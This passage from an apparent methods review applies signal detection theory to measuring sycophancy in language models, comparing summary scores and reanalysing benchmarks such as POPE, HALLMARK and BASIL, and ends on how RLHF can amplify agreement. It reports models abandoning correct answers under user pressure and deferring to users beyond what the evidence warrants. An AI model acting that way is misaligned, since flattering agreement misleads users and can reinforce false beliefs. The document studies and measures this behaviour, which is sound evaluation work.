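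Tuning a model for F1 can thus create an agreement bias. With a d' of 1 and balanced claims, F1 is highest at a c of about −0.58. Moving from a c of 0 to that threshold raises F1 only from 0.69 to 0.72, but it raises the share of false claims the model agrees with from 31% to 53%.

The effect can be extreme when the classifier's scores carry almost no information about a rare category. Lipton and colleagues trained a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and chose thresholds that maximised the average F1 across terms. The system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

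### What other summary scores correct

Several scores avoid some of these problems. Macro-F1 averages the F1 with "true" as the positive class and the F1 with "false" as the positive class. Youden's index, J, is H − F, the height above the diagonal of a point on the ROC curve. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims, which equals (J + 1)/2.

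The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between whether a claim is true and whether the model agrees with it. If q is the share of all claims that the model accepts, then:

MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

The table shows how each score responds to a change of threshold and a change of mix:

| Model and mix | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
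| d' = 1, c = 0, 50% true | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| d' = 1, c = −0.8, 50% true | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| d' = 1, c = 0, 80% true | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Agrees with everything, 80% true | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 (by convention) |

Balanced accuracy, J, macro-F1 and MCC all rank the model that agrees with everything last, and none of them changes if the tester swaps the positive and negative classes. Only macro-F1 and MCC depend on the mix of true and false claims. But all four scores fall when only the threshold moves, so none of them measures discrimination alone.

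*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if two pictures show the same animal, lists balanced accuracies of 69% for a d' of 1, 84% for 2 and 93% for 3. These figures hold only when c is 0. The more lenient person in the memory test described earlier had a d' of 2 and a c of −1, which gives a balanced accuracy of 74%. A reader who used the paper's figures to convert that 74% back to d' would get about 1.3 instead of 2.

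*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing between language models that act as judges. In one example, two judges checked 1,000 responses for policy violations, and 83 of the responses were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15% of the other responses, while Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged about 8%. Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 were all higher for B, but balanced accuracy was higher for A (0.81 versus 0.75).

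Most of that gap comes from B's stricter threshold. Their counts give a d' of about 1.76 for A and 1.60 for B, a difference well within sampling error for 83 violations. If the equal-variance model holds, giving B the same c as A would raise its balanced accuracy to nearly 0.79.

A larger test shows the same problem with MCC. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked language models to find fabricated or incorrect citations among 1,119 references, of which about 54% were bad. Here a bad citation is the signal, so a negative c means that the model flags citations readily. The table adds balanced accuracy, d' and c, calculated from the published rates:

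| Model | H | F | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.37 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 | −0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.59 | 0.85 |

F1 ranks DeepSeek-V3.2 above Gemini 2.5 Pro, although DeepSeek flagged 70% of the valid citations and its d' is about half of Gemini's. Flagging every citation would have given an F1 of 0.70, which is also higher than Gemini's. MCC and balanced accuracy rank Gemini above DeepSeek but clearly below GPT-5.4. The d' values of Gemini and GPT-5.4 are too close to separate. The two models differ mainly in that Gemini flags a citation only on much stronger evidence.

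### The share of "yes" answers in POPE

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a widely used benchmark that has reported a measure of bias alongside F1 from the start. Models that process images answer questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the object is present for half the questions. The absent objects are chosen at random in one version, from common objects in another, and from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture in the "adversarial" version. No user states a belief, so POPE can reveal a general bias toward "yes" but not deference to a user.

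Li and colleagues made F1 the main score but also reported the share of "yes" answers, without which some of the results would be misleading. In an adversarial test for which software had identified the objects, LLaVA had a higher F1 than MiniGPT-4 (66.4 versus 62.7). But LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.4% of the questions and was right 49.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. MiniGPT-4 answered "yes" to 52.1% and was right 61.9% of the time.

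On a balanced test, accuracy and the share of "yes" answers are together enough to recover both rates:

H = accuracy + "yes" share − 0.5

F = "yes" share − accuracy + 0.5

MiniGPT-4's rates are 64% and 40%, so its d' is about 0.6 and its c is close to 0. Both of LLaVA's rates are above 99%, where d' is too unstable to be useful.

The "yes" share can also rise without any change in a model's threshold for saying "yes". InstructBLIP answered "yes" to 55% of questions when the absent objects were random and 69% when they were adversarial. Its hit rate hardly changed (94% and 93%), but its false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 45% because the adversarial objects were more plausible. This lowered d' from 2.5 to 1.6. It also shifted c from −0.29 to −0.68, because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the curves, which had moved. Testers should therefore compare values of c or d' only when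 they come from the same questions.

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". This measure is easy to interpret and shows the direction of the bias, but it shrinks as discrimination improves. On balanced questions with c fixed at −0.8, the excess of "yes" answers falls from 26 points when d' is 1 to 12 points when d' is 3.

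Later work on POPE shows why the bias matters when testing a remedy. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) was meant to stop models from reporting objects that aren't there. It compares a model's answer probabilities for an image with those for a distorted copy, and adjusts the answer to favour what the original supports. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that VCD mainly makes models say "yes" more often. The distorted images drew mostly "no" answers, so correcting for them pushed the model toward "yes".

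To show how little this had to do with seeing objects, they tried two crude alternatives. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other forced a "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with random absent objects, with the last four columns calculated from the first two:

| Method | Accuracy | "Yes" share | H | F | d' | c |
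|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 2.71 | 0.59 |
| "Yes" when the answer is close | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 | 0.35 |

VCD raised accuracy by offsetting the model's bias toward "no", even though d' fell. Part of that fall may come from unequal spreads, but forcing a "yes" in close cases gave almost as many hits as VCD with far fewer false alarms. VCD also made the two other models that Yin and colleagues tested on these questions more accurate without raising d'. With adversarial objects, VCD pushed LLaVA-1.5-7B past an even split to 53.1% "yes" answers, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.9%.

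Less random answering also explains some of the gains that earlier papers reported. Those papers sampled the model's answers in proportion to their probabilities, and VCD includes a rule that removes improbable answers. When Yin and colleagues applied this rule alone to another set of images, accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.4%, with almost no change in the share of "yes" answers. The rule produced a real increase in d', from about 2.0 to 2.2, but did not improve the model's vision.

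The way researchers read a model's answers can change the measured bias. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) examined a method that compares the probabilities of two vocabulary entries, one for "yes" and one for "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B never produced either one in 9,000 answers, because it used versions that begin with a space and a capital letter. On the adversarial questions, the method gave a "yes" share of 76% and an F1 of 0.761, while reading the words the model produced gave 45% and 0.822. The 6.1-point difference in F1 is larger than the adversarial improvement in five of the six papers they surveyed, none of which stated how it read the answers.

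POPE's answer key is another source of error. *RePOPE* (2025) found more mistakes among the questions marked "yes" than among those marked "no", and correcting them considerably changed how models ranked by F1. Many models also exceed 90% on both kinds of question, so POPE no longer separates strong models well. Researchers still use it. *Beyond Logits* (2026), for example, reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on POPE.

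### How a flip rate combines corrections and errors

In tests where a user disputes the model's answer, a flip rate counts every change, whether it fixes a mistake or introduces one. Suppose two models, P and Q, each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then disputes every answer:

| | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Flip rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
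| Model P | 6 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 30% | 78% |
| Model Q | 28 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 30% | 34% |

The flip rate is the same, although P improved by 18 points and Q got worse by 26.

If the user always names the right answer when the model is wrong, and a wrong answer when it is right, then H is the share of valid corrections the model accepts and F is the share of wrong ones. With a for the model's initial accuracy, and counting only changes to the answer the user names:

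flip rate = aF + (1 − a)H

The flip rate is the share of all the user's claims that the model accepts, so it has the same limits as the share of "yes" answers in POPE. It also depends on how often the model's initial answers were correct. Model P has an H of 60% and an F of 10%. On easier questions, where 90% of its initial answers were correct, the same two rates would give a flip rate of only 15%. P would look half as sycophantic even though it responds to users in the same way.

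The SycEval benchmark's headline sycophancy rate combines changes from right answers to wrong ones with changes from wrong to right, though it also reports the two separately. Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) note in *PARROT* that the combined rate was near 58%, and that most of the changes were from wrong to right. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticise SycEval in *FIGS* for treating justified changes as sycophancy. In their benchmark, a model fails if it gives up a supported position when the user merely insists, or if it refuses to revise a position when the user supplies good evidence.

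Huang and Zhang measured whether models changed their answers in the right direction by subtracting the rate at which they gave up correct answers from the rate at which they gave up wrong ones. Their arithmetic problems had only two possible answers, so this difference is Youden's index for corrections. They compared right and wrong answers only on problems of the same difficulty. When the user gave a fairly confident opposing opinion, the difference was 51.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −16.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet mostly corrected itself, while Haiku was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

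Some researchers count only the correct answers that a model abandons. This avoids mixing the two directions, but it measures only F. PARROT has a similar gap because its user always endorses a wrong option. GPT-5 followed the user in 4% of cases and GPT-4 in 80%, which shows a large difference in F but not whether GPT-5 would accept a valid correction. The 80% also combines different failures, since GPT-4 gave up a right answer in 54% of all cases and swapped one wrong answer for the user's in 17%.

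Reporting corrections as well is better, but the two rates can't be compared directly. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model moved to a wrong answer in 41.8% and 43.1% of the cases where they had been right. Under the same pressure, they moved to the right answer in 12.5% and 14.0% of the cases where they had been wrong. Random switching could produce a similar gap without any preference for errors, because any change from a right answer is a mistake, while a wrong answer can also change to another wrong one. On questions with four options, a model that switched at random 42% of the time would correct only 14% of its errors.

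In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned right answers under pressure without evidence, and how often they corrected wrong answers when given a reference note. After the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure, its rate of abandoning right answers on a set of fact-checking questions fell by 32.9 percentage points. That would look like a success in a test that used only false claims, but the model's rate of justified corrections also fell by about 50 points. The two rates don't give a d' for judging users' claims, because only the correction condition included evidence.

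### When accuracy or cost is the better score

The case for d' and c is that they help to diagnose a fault. They don't say which model will do best in a particular job, because users get the answers that a model gives at its actual threshold. If the test has the same mix of claims as the job, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the model with the highest accuracy is the right choice. If one error is worse, the tester can compare the expected cost per claim:

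expected cost = p(1 − H) × cost of a miss + (1 − p)F × cost of a false alarm

A model with a lower d' can have the lower cost if its threshold suits the job better.

F1 suits information retrieval, the field it came from, because a search engine correctly leaves out so many irrelevant documents that counting them would make almost any engine look good. Youden's index (J) suits a judge used to compare how often two models misbehave. Collot and colleagues show that the difference between the rates the judge reports is, on average, J times the true difference. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. This assumes that the judge makes the same errors for every model, which would fail if it favoured models from its own family.

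The citation checker that is most useful as it stands may not be the one that best distinguishes bad citations from good ones. Suppose a conference checks 10,000 citations, 2% of which are bad. At the rates in the table above, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would find 183 of the 200 bad citations but also flag about 1,580 good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would find only 95 but flag 490 good ones. If people must check every flag and have time for about 600, Gemini is the better choice as it stands. But Sonnet's higher d' suggests that using Sonnet with a stricter threshold would be better still. If the equal-variance model holds, Sonnet could find about 153 of the bad citations while flagging the same 490 good ones.

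## Deciding whether a lean toward agreement is excessive

A negative criterion can be appropriate. If most user claims are true, a model that is unsure about a claim will usually be right to agree with it. To decide whether a model leans too far toward agreement, the tester has to compare its c with the best value, which depends on what share of claims are true and how bad it is to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

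### The best criterion

Suppose that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so that the model should agree whenever a claim is more likely true than false. Let x be the evidence for a claim, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. In the equal-variance model, the height of the true-claim curve at x divided by the height of the false-claim curve is e^(d'x). Multiplying this by the ratio of true to false claims gives the odds that the claim is true:

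odds = e^(d'x) × P(true) / P(false)

The best threshold is the point where the odds are even. Setting them to 1 and solving for x gives the best criterion:

c* = ln(P(false) / P(true)) / d'

If half the claims are true, c* is 0. If 80% are true, c* is −0.92 for a model with a d' of 1.5 and −2.77 for one with a d' of 0.5:

| d' | c | H | F | Accuracy when 80% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 77% |
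| 1.5 | −0.92 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | −2.77 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 80% |

The poor discriminator should agree with nearly everything, because its evidence is almost never strong enough to outweigh odds of four to one. It then does no better than a model that ignores the evidence, but much better than it would with a neutral threshold.

Unequal costs change the formula only slightly:

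c* = ln((P(false) × cost of accepting a false claim) / (P(true) × cost of rejecting a true one)) / d'

If 80% of claims are true and accepting a false one is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, the two products are equal and c* returns to 0. The model should then agree only with claims that are more than 80% likely to be true. If accepting a false claim is ten times as bad, c* rises to 0.61 when d' is 1.5. When the two curves have different spreads, the formula no longer holds exactly, but the tester can calculate the expected loss at each point of the ROC curve and choose the point where it is lowest.

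The formula can also be solved for the share of true claims at which a model's c is optimal. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, that share is 1 / (1 + e^(c × d')). Model A, with a d' of 1.90 and a c of −0.70, leans toward agreement by the right amount if about 79% of claims are true. It leans too far if fewer are true, and not far enough if more are.

The size of c alone can therefore be misleading. When users claimed expertise in Basta and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a c of −1.15 and a d' of only 0.48. With a d' that low, even this extreme-looking c would be optimal if roughly 63% of users' corrections were valid. DeepSeek would still respond correctly to only about 65% of corrections in that case, mostly because it is poor at telling valid corrections from invalid ones. GPT-6 Luna had a d' of 1.75, so its c of 0.60 would be optimal if only 26% of corrections were valid.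 If most corrections are valid in practice, Luna is too reluctant to accept them.

Telling a model what share of claims are true will not reliably produce the best criterion, because the assistants Laubrock tested mostly adjusted too much.

### What a user's assertion is worth

A user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia has given the model some evidence that it is. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often such users assert a claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and users name the right one with probability r. Their assertion then multiplies the odds of the answer they name by r / (1 − r). A user who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, and one who is right half the time leaves them unchanged.

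On the evidence scale, this shifts the best criterion toward agreement by ln(r / (1 − r)) / d'. At a d' of 1.5 and an r of 80%, the shift is 0.92. A base rate of 80% gives the same shift, because if users are right 80% of the time, then 80% of the claims they assert are true.

This makes it easy to count the assertion twice. A tester might start from a base rate of 80%, because most of what users say is true, and then raise the odds from 4 to 16 because a user made the claim. The threshold would fall to −1.85, and a model with a d' of 1.5 would accept 86% of false claims instead of 57%. The tester can either use the share of users' claims that are true and add nothing for the assertion, or start from the odds that a claim is true when nobody has asserted it and multiply them by the value of the assertion, but not both.

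Other kinds of double counting are harder to spot. A user who repeats a claim three times gives hardly more evidence than one who says it once. The same is true of a user who adds "my textbook agrees" after taking the claim from that textbook. And if a popular myth has misled both the user and the texts the model was trained on, the user's belief adds little to what the model learned from those texts. The right value of r is therefore how often users are right about claims the model rates as equally plausible, which may be lower than how often they are right overall.

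A tester can estimate how much of a shift in c is justified. Suppose a user's assertion lowers a model's c from 0 to −0.60 while d' stays at 1.5. This shift gives the assertion a weight of 0.90 in log-odds, which would be right for users who are correct 71% of the time. If users are actually correct 60% of the time, a shift of 0.27 was justified and the other 0.33 was excessive.

Models respond to signs of how reliable a source is. Shapira and colleagues told four frontier models that the source of a wrong answer was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed the source more often as the stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. These results fit the idea that models treat assertions as evidence, but they do not show that models give assertions the right weight.

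As Guo and colleagues' results suggested, models also yield more when they have less evidence of their own, as a good reasoner would. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models, now old, questions first without a suggestion and then with a user suggesting a wrong answer. When answering without written reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini adopted the suggestion on 5.5% of the questions it had originally got right and 13.4% of those it had got wrong. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 32.1% and 61.4%. Yielding on nearly a third of the questions it had originally got right is hard to justify unless GPT-3.5 was unsure of many of those answers.

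Treating assertions as evidence and deferring to users may also depend on some of the same weights in a model. In each of two small models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer right answers from credible sources. When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. By comparison, two searches for sycophancy weights using different samples had 70% to 85% of their weights in common, so the overlap between the two behaviors is substantial but far from complete.

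Shapira and colleagues argue that one should judge a change of answer by the support the model had at the time, not by whether the new answer turned out right. The best criterion fits this principle because it is a policy for many claims with similar evidence. A model that follows it will accept some false claims, and those errors are not signs of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight to give a user's confidence or claimed expertise, which depends on the model's intended role and on what is at stake.

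### Comparing a model's shift with Bayes' rule

When a source's accuracy is stated, Bayes' rule gives how much weight to put on its advice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this to test how models respond to advice. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, then saw an answer attributed to another language model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

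When Google's Gemma 3 12B could not see its own first answer, it changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warranted if the adviser disagreed, but only about 1.1 times as much if the adviser agreed. When it could see that answer, it changed its mind 39% of the time after the adviser disagreed, compared with 85% when it could not. It still gave the opposing advice about twice its due weight after Kumaran and colleagues allowed for the effect of seeing the answer.

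An ideal reasoner would switch only if the adviser's accuracy were higher than its own confidence. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and the adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, Gemma switched about half the time even when it had been 77% confident. At a stated accuracy of 70%, it switched half the time when it had been 96% confident, though Bayes' rule would have left it 91% confident in its first answer. This is good evidence of excessive deference, because the correct weight to give the advice was known. But the adviser was another model, and users have no stated accuracy.

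BASIL, a method for measuring sycophancy, applies Bayes' rule to questions that may have no agreed answer. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models to predict how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was culturally acceptable, with 500 cases of each kind. For an outcome X and a piece of evidence E, the model states the probability of X, the probability of E if X is true, and the probability of E if X is false. Bayes' rule combines them into the probability that the model should give X after learning E:

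P*(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / (P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X))

The model also gives that final probability directly in response to three versions of the question. The first presents only the evidence. In the second, a named third party believes X because of the evidence, and in the third, the user does ("I believe...").

Atwell and colleagues calculate two measures. The descriptive one is the change in the log-odds of X from one version to the next. The normative one is the change in Bayesian error, the typical distance (root mean square) between the probability the model states and P*. These are the descriptive results when the models stated each probability once:

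| Model | Shift when a third party believes X | Further shift when the user believes it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models moved further toward the user's belief than toward the same belief held by someone else. The difference was small for GPT-4o mini, since most of its shift occurred regardless of who held the belief. The two Llama models hardly responded to a third party, so almost all of their shift was specific to the user. The extra shift toward the user's belief is excessive unless users are better judges than the named third party.

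It is less clear whether the whole shift is excessive. The shift between the version with no opinion and the one with the user's opinion ranged from 0.15 for Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. If the stated probabilities are roughly calibrated, these shifts would be right for users who are correct 54% and 76% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because the version with no opinion presents the evidence as a known fact, while the other two mention it only as somebody's reason for believing X.

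The normative results are weaker evidence. The models' Bayesian error was already between 0.20 and 0.45 before anyone expressed a belief, and the user's opinion changed it by between −0.03 and 0.06. Atwell and colleagues also report that error rose when the user's opinion pushed a model further past P*, but moving further past P* always increases the error. Moreover, P* leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that gave that opinion the right weight would still appear to have made an error.

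P* is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Suppose a model assigns X a probability of 60%, and assigns E a probability of 50% if X is true and 20% if X is false. P* is then 79%. If the model had assigned 40% instead of 20%, P* would be 65%. A model whose stated final probability was 72% would have moved too little in the first case and too far in the second.

Models' stated probabilities are often inconsistent enough to matter. P* was undefined in 6.3% of cases, which Atwell and colleagues excluded, and was exactly 0 or 1 in another 16.7%. Before anyone gave an opinion, GPT-4o mini's error was 0.20 when it stated a percentage, but 0.42 when it predicted how many times out of ten it would give a particular answer. BASIL is therefore more convincing as a comparison between users and third parties than as a measure of how far a model is from the ideal.

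### Truth bias and sincerity

Lie detection researchers study truth bias, which looks similar to agreement bias. It is the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are, and researchers usually measure it as the share of messages that a judge calls honest. Language models had a very strong truth bias in early tests. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found rates of 59% to 64% for people and 67% to 99% for models such as GPT-4.

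Later models vary much more. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) still found that o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 did well on true statements and poorly on deceptive ones. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, using 100 of each. The last three columns follow from the published rates:

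| Model | Judged genuine | Accuracy | d' | c | Share of genuine reviews at which this c is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50.5% | 73.5% | 1.26 | −0.02 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 56.0% | 0.97 | −1.57 | 82% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 68.0% | 62.0% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.5% | 60.5% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 64.5% | 59.0% | 0.49 | −0.37 | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.5% | 51.5% | 0.08 | −0.04 | 50% |

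GPT-4.1 had one of the lowest accuracies, but its discrimination (d') was at least as good as most of the other models'. Its threshold would suit a website where about 82% of reviews were genuine. DeepSeek V3 had almost no truth bias but performed close to chance.

Jittham also reports that truth bias rose when a user disputed the models' answers, but the figures for that condition are inconsistent. GPT-4.1 had called only 15 of the 200 reviews invented, and it reportedly changed 31 answers. Since at most 15 answers could have changed to "genuine", at least 16 must have changed to "invented". That would lower the share it called genuine, but the reported share rose to 96.5%.

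*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), the largest of these recent studies, found a smaller truth bias on average. It covers 39,200 judgments by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 700 texts, including reviews, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. The models judged 58.3% of the texts truthful and were right 54.6% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.24 and a c of about −0.21. With so little discrimination, a truth bias of this size would be justified if just 51% of the texts were truthful.

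Each prompt in that study described one of seven theories of deception. Across the theories, the share judged truthful ranged from 32% to 88%, but accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule to apply when they had little evidence, rather than better information about who was lying.

These results are weak evidence of how models judge users' claims, because judging whether a speaker is sincere is a different task from judging whether a claim is true. A user who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is probably sincere but wrong. A model can check that claim against what it has learned, but to detect a fake review it must rely on details and style. A model could have a d' near 0 when judging sincerity and above 2 when judging truth.

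Users' sincerity matters mainly because it affects how often their claims are right, and that effect may be small. If 98% of users are sincere and sincere users are right 80% of the time, then users overall are right about 78% of the time, even if every insincere user says something false.

### Test sets with half false claims

One objection to most tests of agreement bias is that half of their claims are false. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI and fact-checking. According to this theory, most information is accurate enough to believe. Markowitz and Levine similarly note that their test contained far more lies than everyday communication does. A model adapted to ordinary conversation would then look gullible in a balanced test.

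The objection is right about accuracy. In the table at the start of this section, a model with a d' of 1.5 is more accurate with a c of −0.92 than with a c of 0 when 80% of claims are true. On a balanced test, a c of 0 is more accurate, at 77% compared with 69%.

The mix of true and false claims in a test does not affect H or F, and therefore d' or c, as long as the model sees each claim in a separate conversation and cannot learn the mix. A balanced test also estimates H and F efficiently. But 0 is not necessarily the right value of c just because half of the test claims were false. The tester should measure c on the balanced set and compare it with c* for the mix the model will encounter in use.

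The share of user claims that are true is uncertain and probably varies by situation. It could be lower among claims people ask a model to check than among passing remarks, because people may ask about exactly those claims they doubt.

The main reply to the objection is that false claims may matter most even if they are rare. Suppose 95% of 1,000 claims are true and d' is 1.5. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, the best c is the most accurate one, −1.96. The model then rejects only 3 of the 950 true claims but accepts 44 of the 50 false ones, which makes it nearly useless for catching errors. A neutral threshold would let through only 11 false claims but reject 215 true ones. Each additional false claim caught would bring about six more wrong rejections, which could be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but would be tiresome in casual conversation.

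Agreeing with a false claim can also do more harm than a single error, because it affects what the user believes next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who states an opinion in each round and updates on the chatbot's reply. With some probability, the chatbot picks the reply that most strengthens the user's belief in that opinion. Because the user assumes every reply is impartial, they can become confident in something false even if they reason perfectly from that assumption. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly treats sycophancy as a sampling problem, in which a person who mistakes examples chosen to fit their hypothesis for independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

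These are arguments for giving false agreement more weight, but they do not establish how much. A tester can instead report how much weight it would need for a model's lean to be excessive. If 80% of claims are true, model A's lean becomes excessive when accepting a false claim is about 1.1 times as bad as rejecting a true one. If 95% are true, it becomes excessive at about 5 times as bad.

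## How training shifts discrimination and agreement bias

If a model agrees too readily, the remedy depends partly on how training made it do so. Developers first pretrain a base model on a large amount of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and continues with preference optimization, in which it learns to write replies that people or other models prefer. Any of these stages could change how well the model tells true claims from false ones, how much it defers to users, or how readily it agrees in general.

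### A three-part model of agreement

A simple equation separates these effects:

log-odds of agreeing = w_E × E + w_U × U + b

E is the model's evidence about the claim, which is positive if it supports the claim and negative if it contradicts it. U is the user's stance, which is 1 if the user asserts the claim, −1 if the user denies it, and 0 if nobody is named. The weights w_E and w_U measure how strongly the answer depends on E and U, and b is a constant tendency to agree.

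Rewarding agreement regardless of truth should raise w_U (deference to the user) or b (general readiness to agree). A test can separate the two only if the user denies some claims, because when the user asserts every claim, U is always 1 and only the sum w_U + b affects the model's answers. Training on correct labels should raise w_E if half the claims are true and users are right half the time, because then neither the user's stance nor a constant answer predicts the label. But if the user is wrong in every training example, a model with a negative w_U can always answer correctly without any knowledge of the facts.

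Suppose that E averages 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Irrelevant features of the prompt add random variation to the log-odds, also with a standard deviation of 1, and the model gives the likelier answer. Then:

d' = 2w_E / √(w_E² + 1)

c = −(w_U × U + b) / √(w_E² + 1)

The table shows the result when b is 0 and the user asserts every claim:

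| Training | w_E | w_U | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| Reward for agreeing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.89 | −1.34 |
| Balanced truth labels | 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 1.79 | −0.22 |
| Only mistaken users | 0.5 | −1 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Training on mistaken users cuts agreement with false claims from 50% to 9%, but the trained model rejects two thirds of true claims and discriminates no better than before. A test with only false claims would miss these problems and make the training look successful. Training on truth labels also brings c closer to 0, even though w_U hasn't changed, because the same deference has less effect when the model gives more weight to the evidence. A change in c alone therefore doesn't show that training changed deference.

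### What preference data reward

The best-known explanation of sycophancy is that people reward it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and examined the human judgments used to train such systems. People were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models, which learn to predict human preferences, sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. Optimizing responses to score higher with a preference model sometimes made them less truthful.

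Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If every response that agrees with the user gets a reward g higher than every response that corrects the user, training adds βg to the log-odds of agreeing.

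The effect of training on a model's judgment of claims depends on how g differs between true and false claims. If g is the same for both, training shifts the model toward agreement without improving discrimination. If g is larger for true claims, discrimination improves, even if agreement with false claims also rises.

The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed with false claims beforehand. If βg is 1, a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training will agree 40% of the time afterward, but one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 3%. Shapira and colleagues note that RLHF has little to amplify when the base model is confident in its own knowledge.

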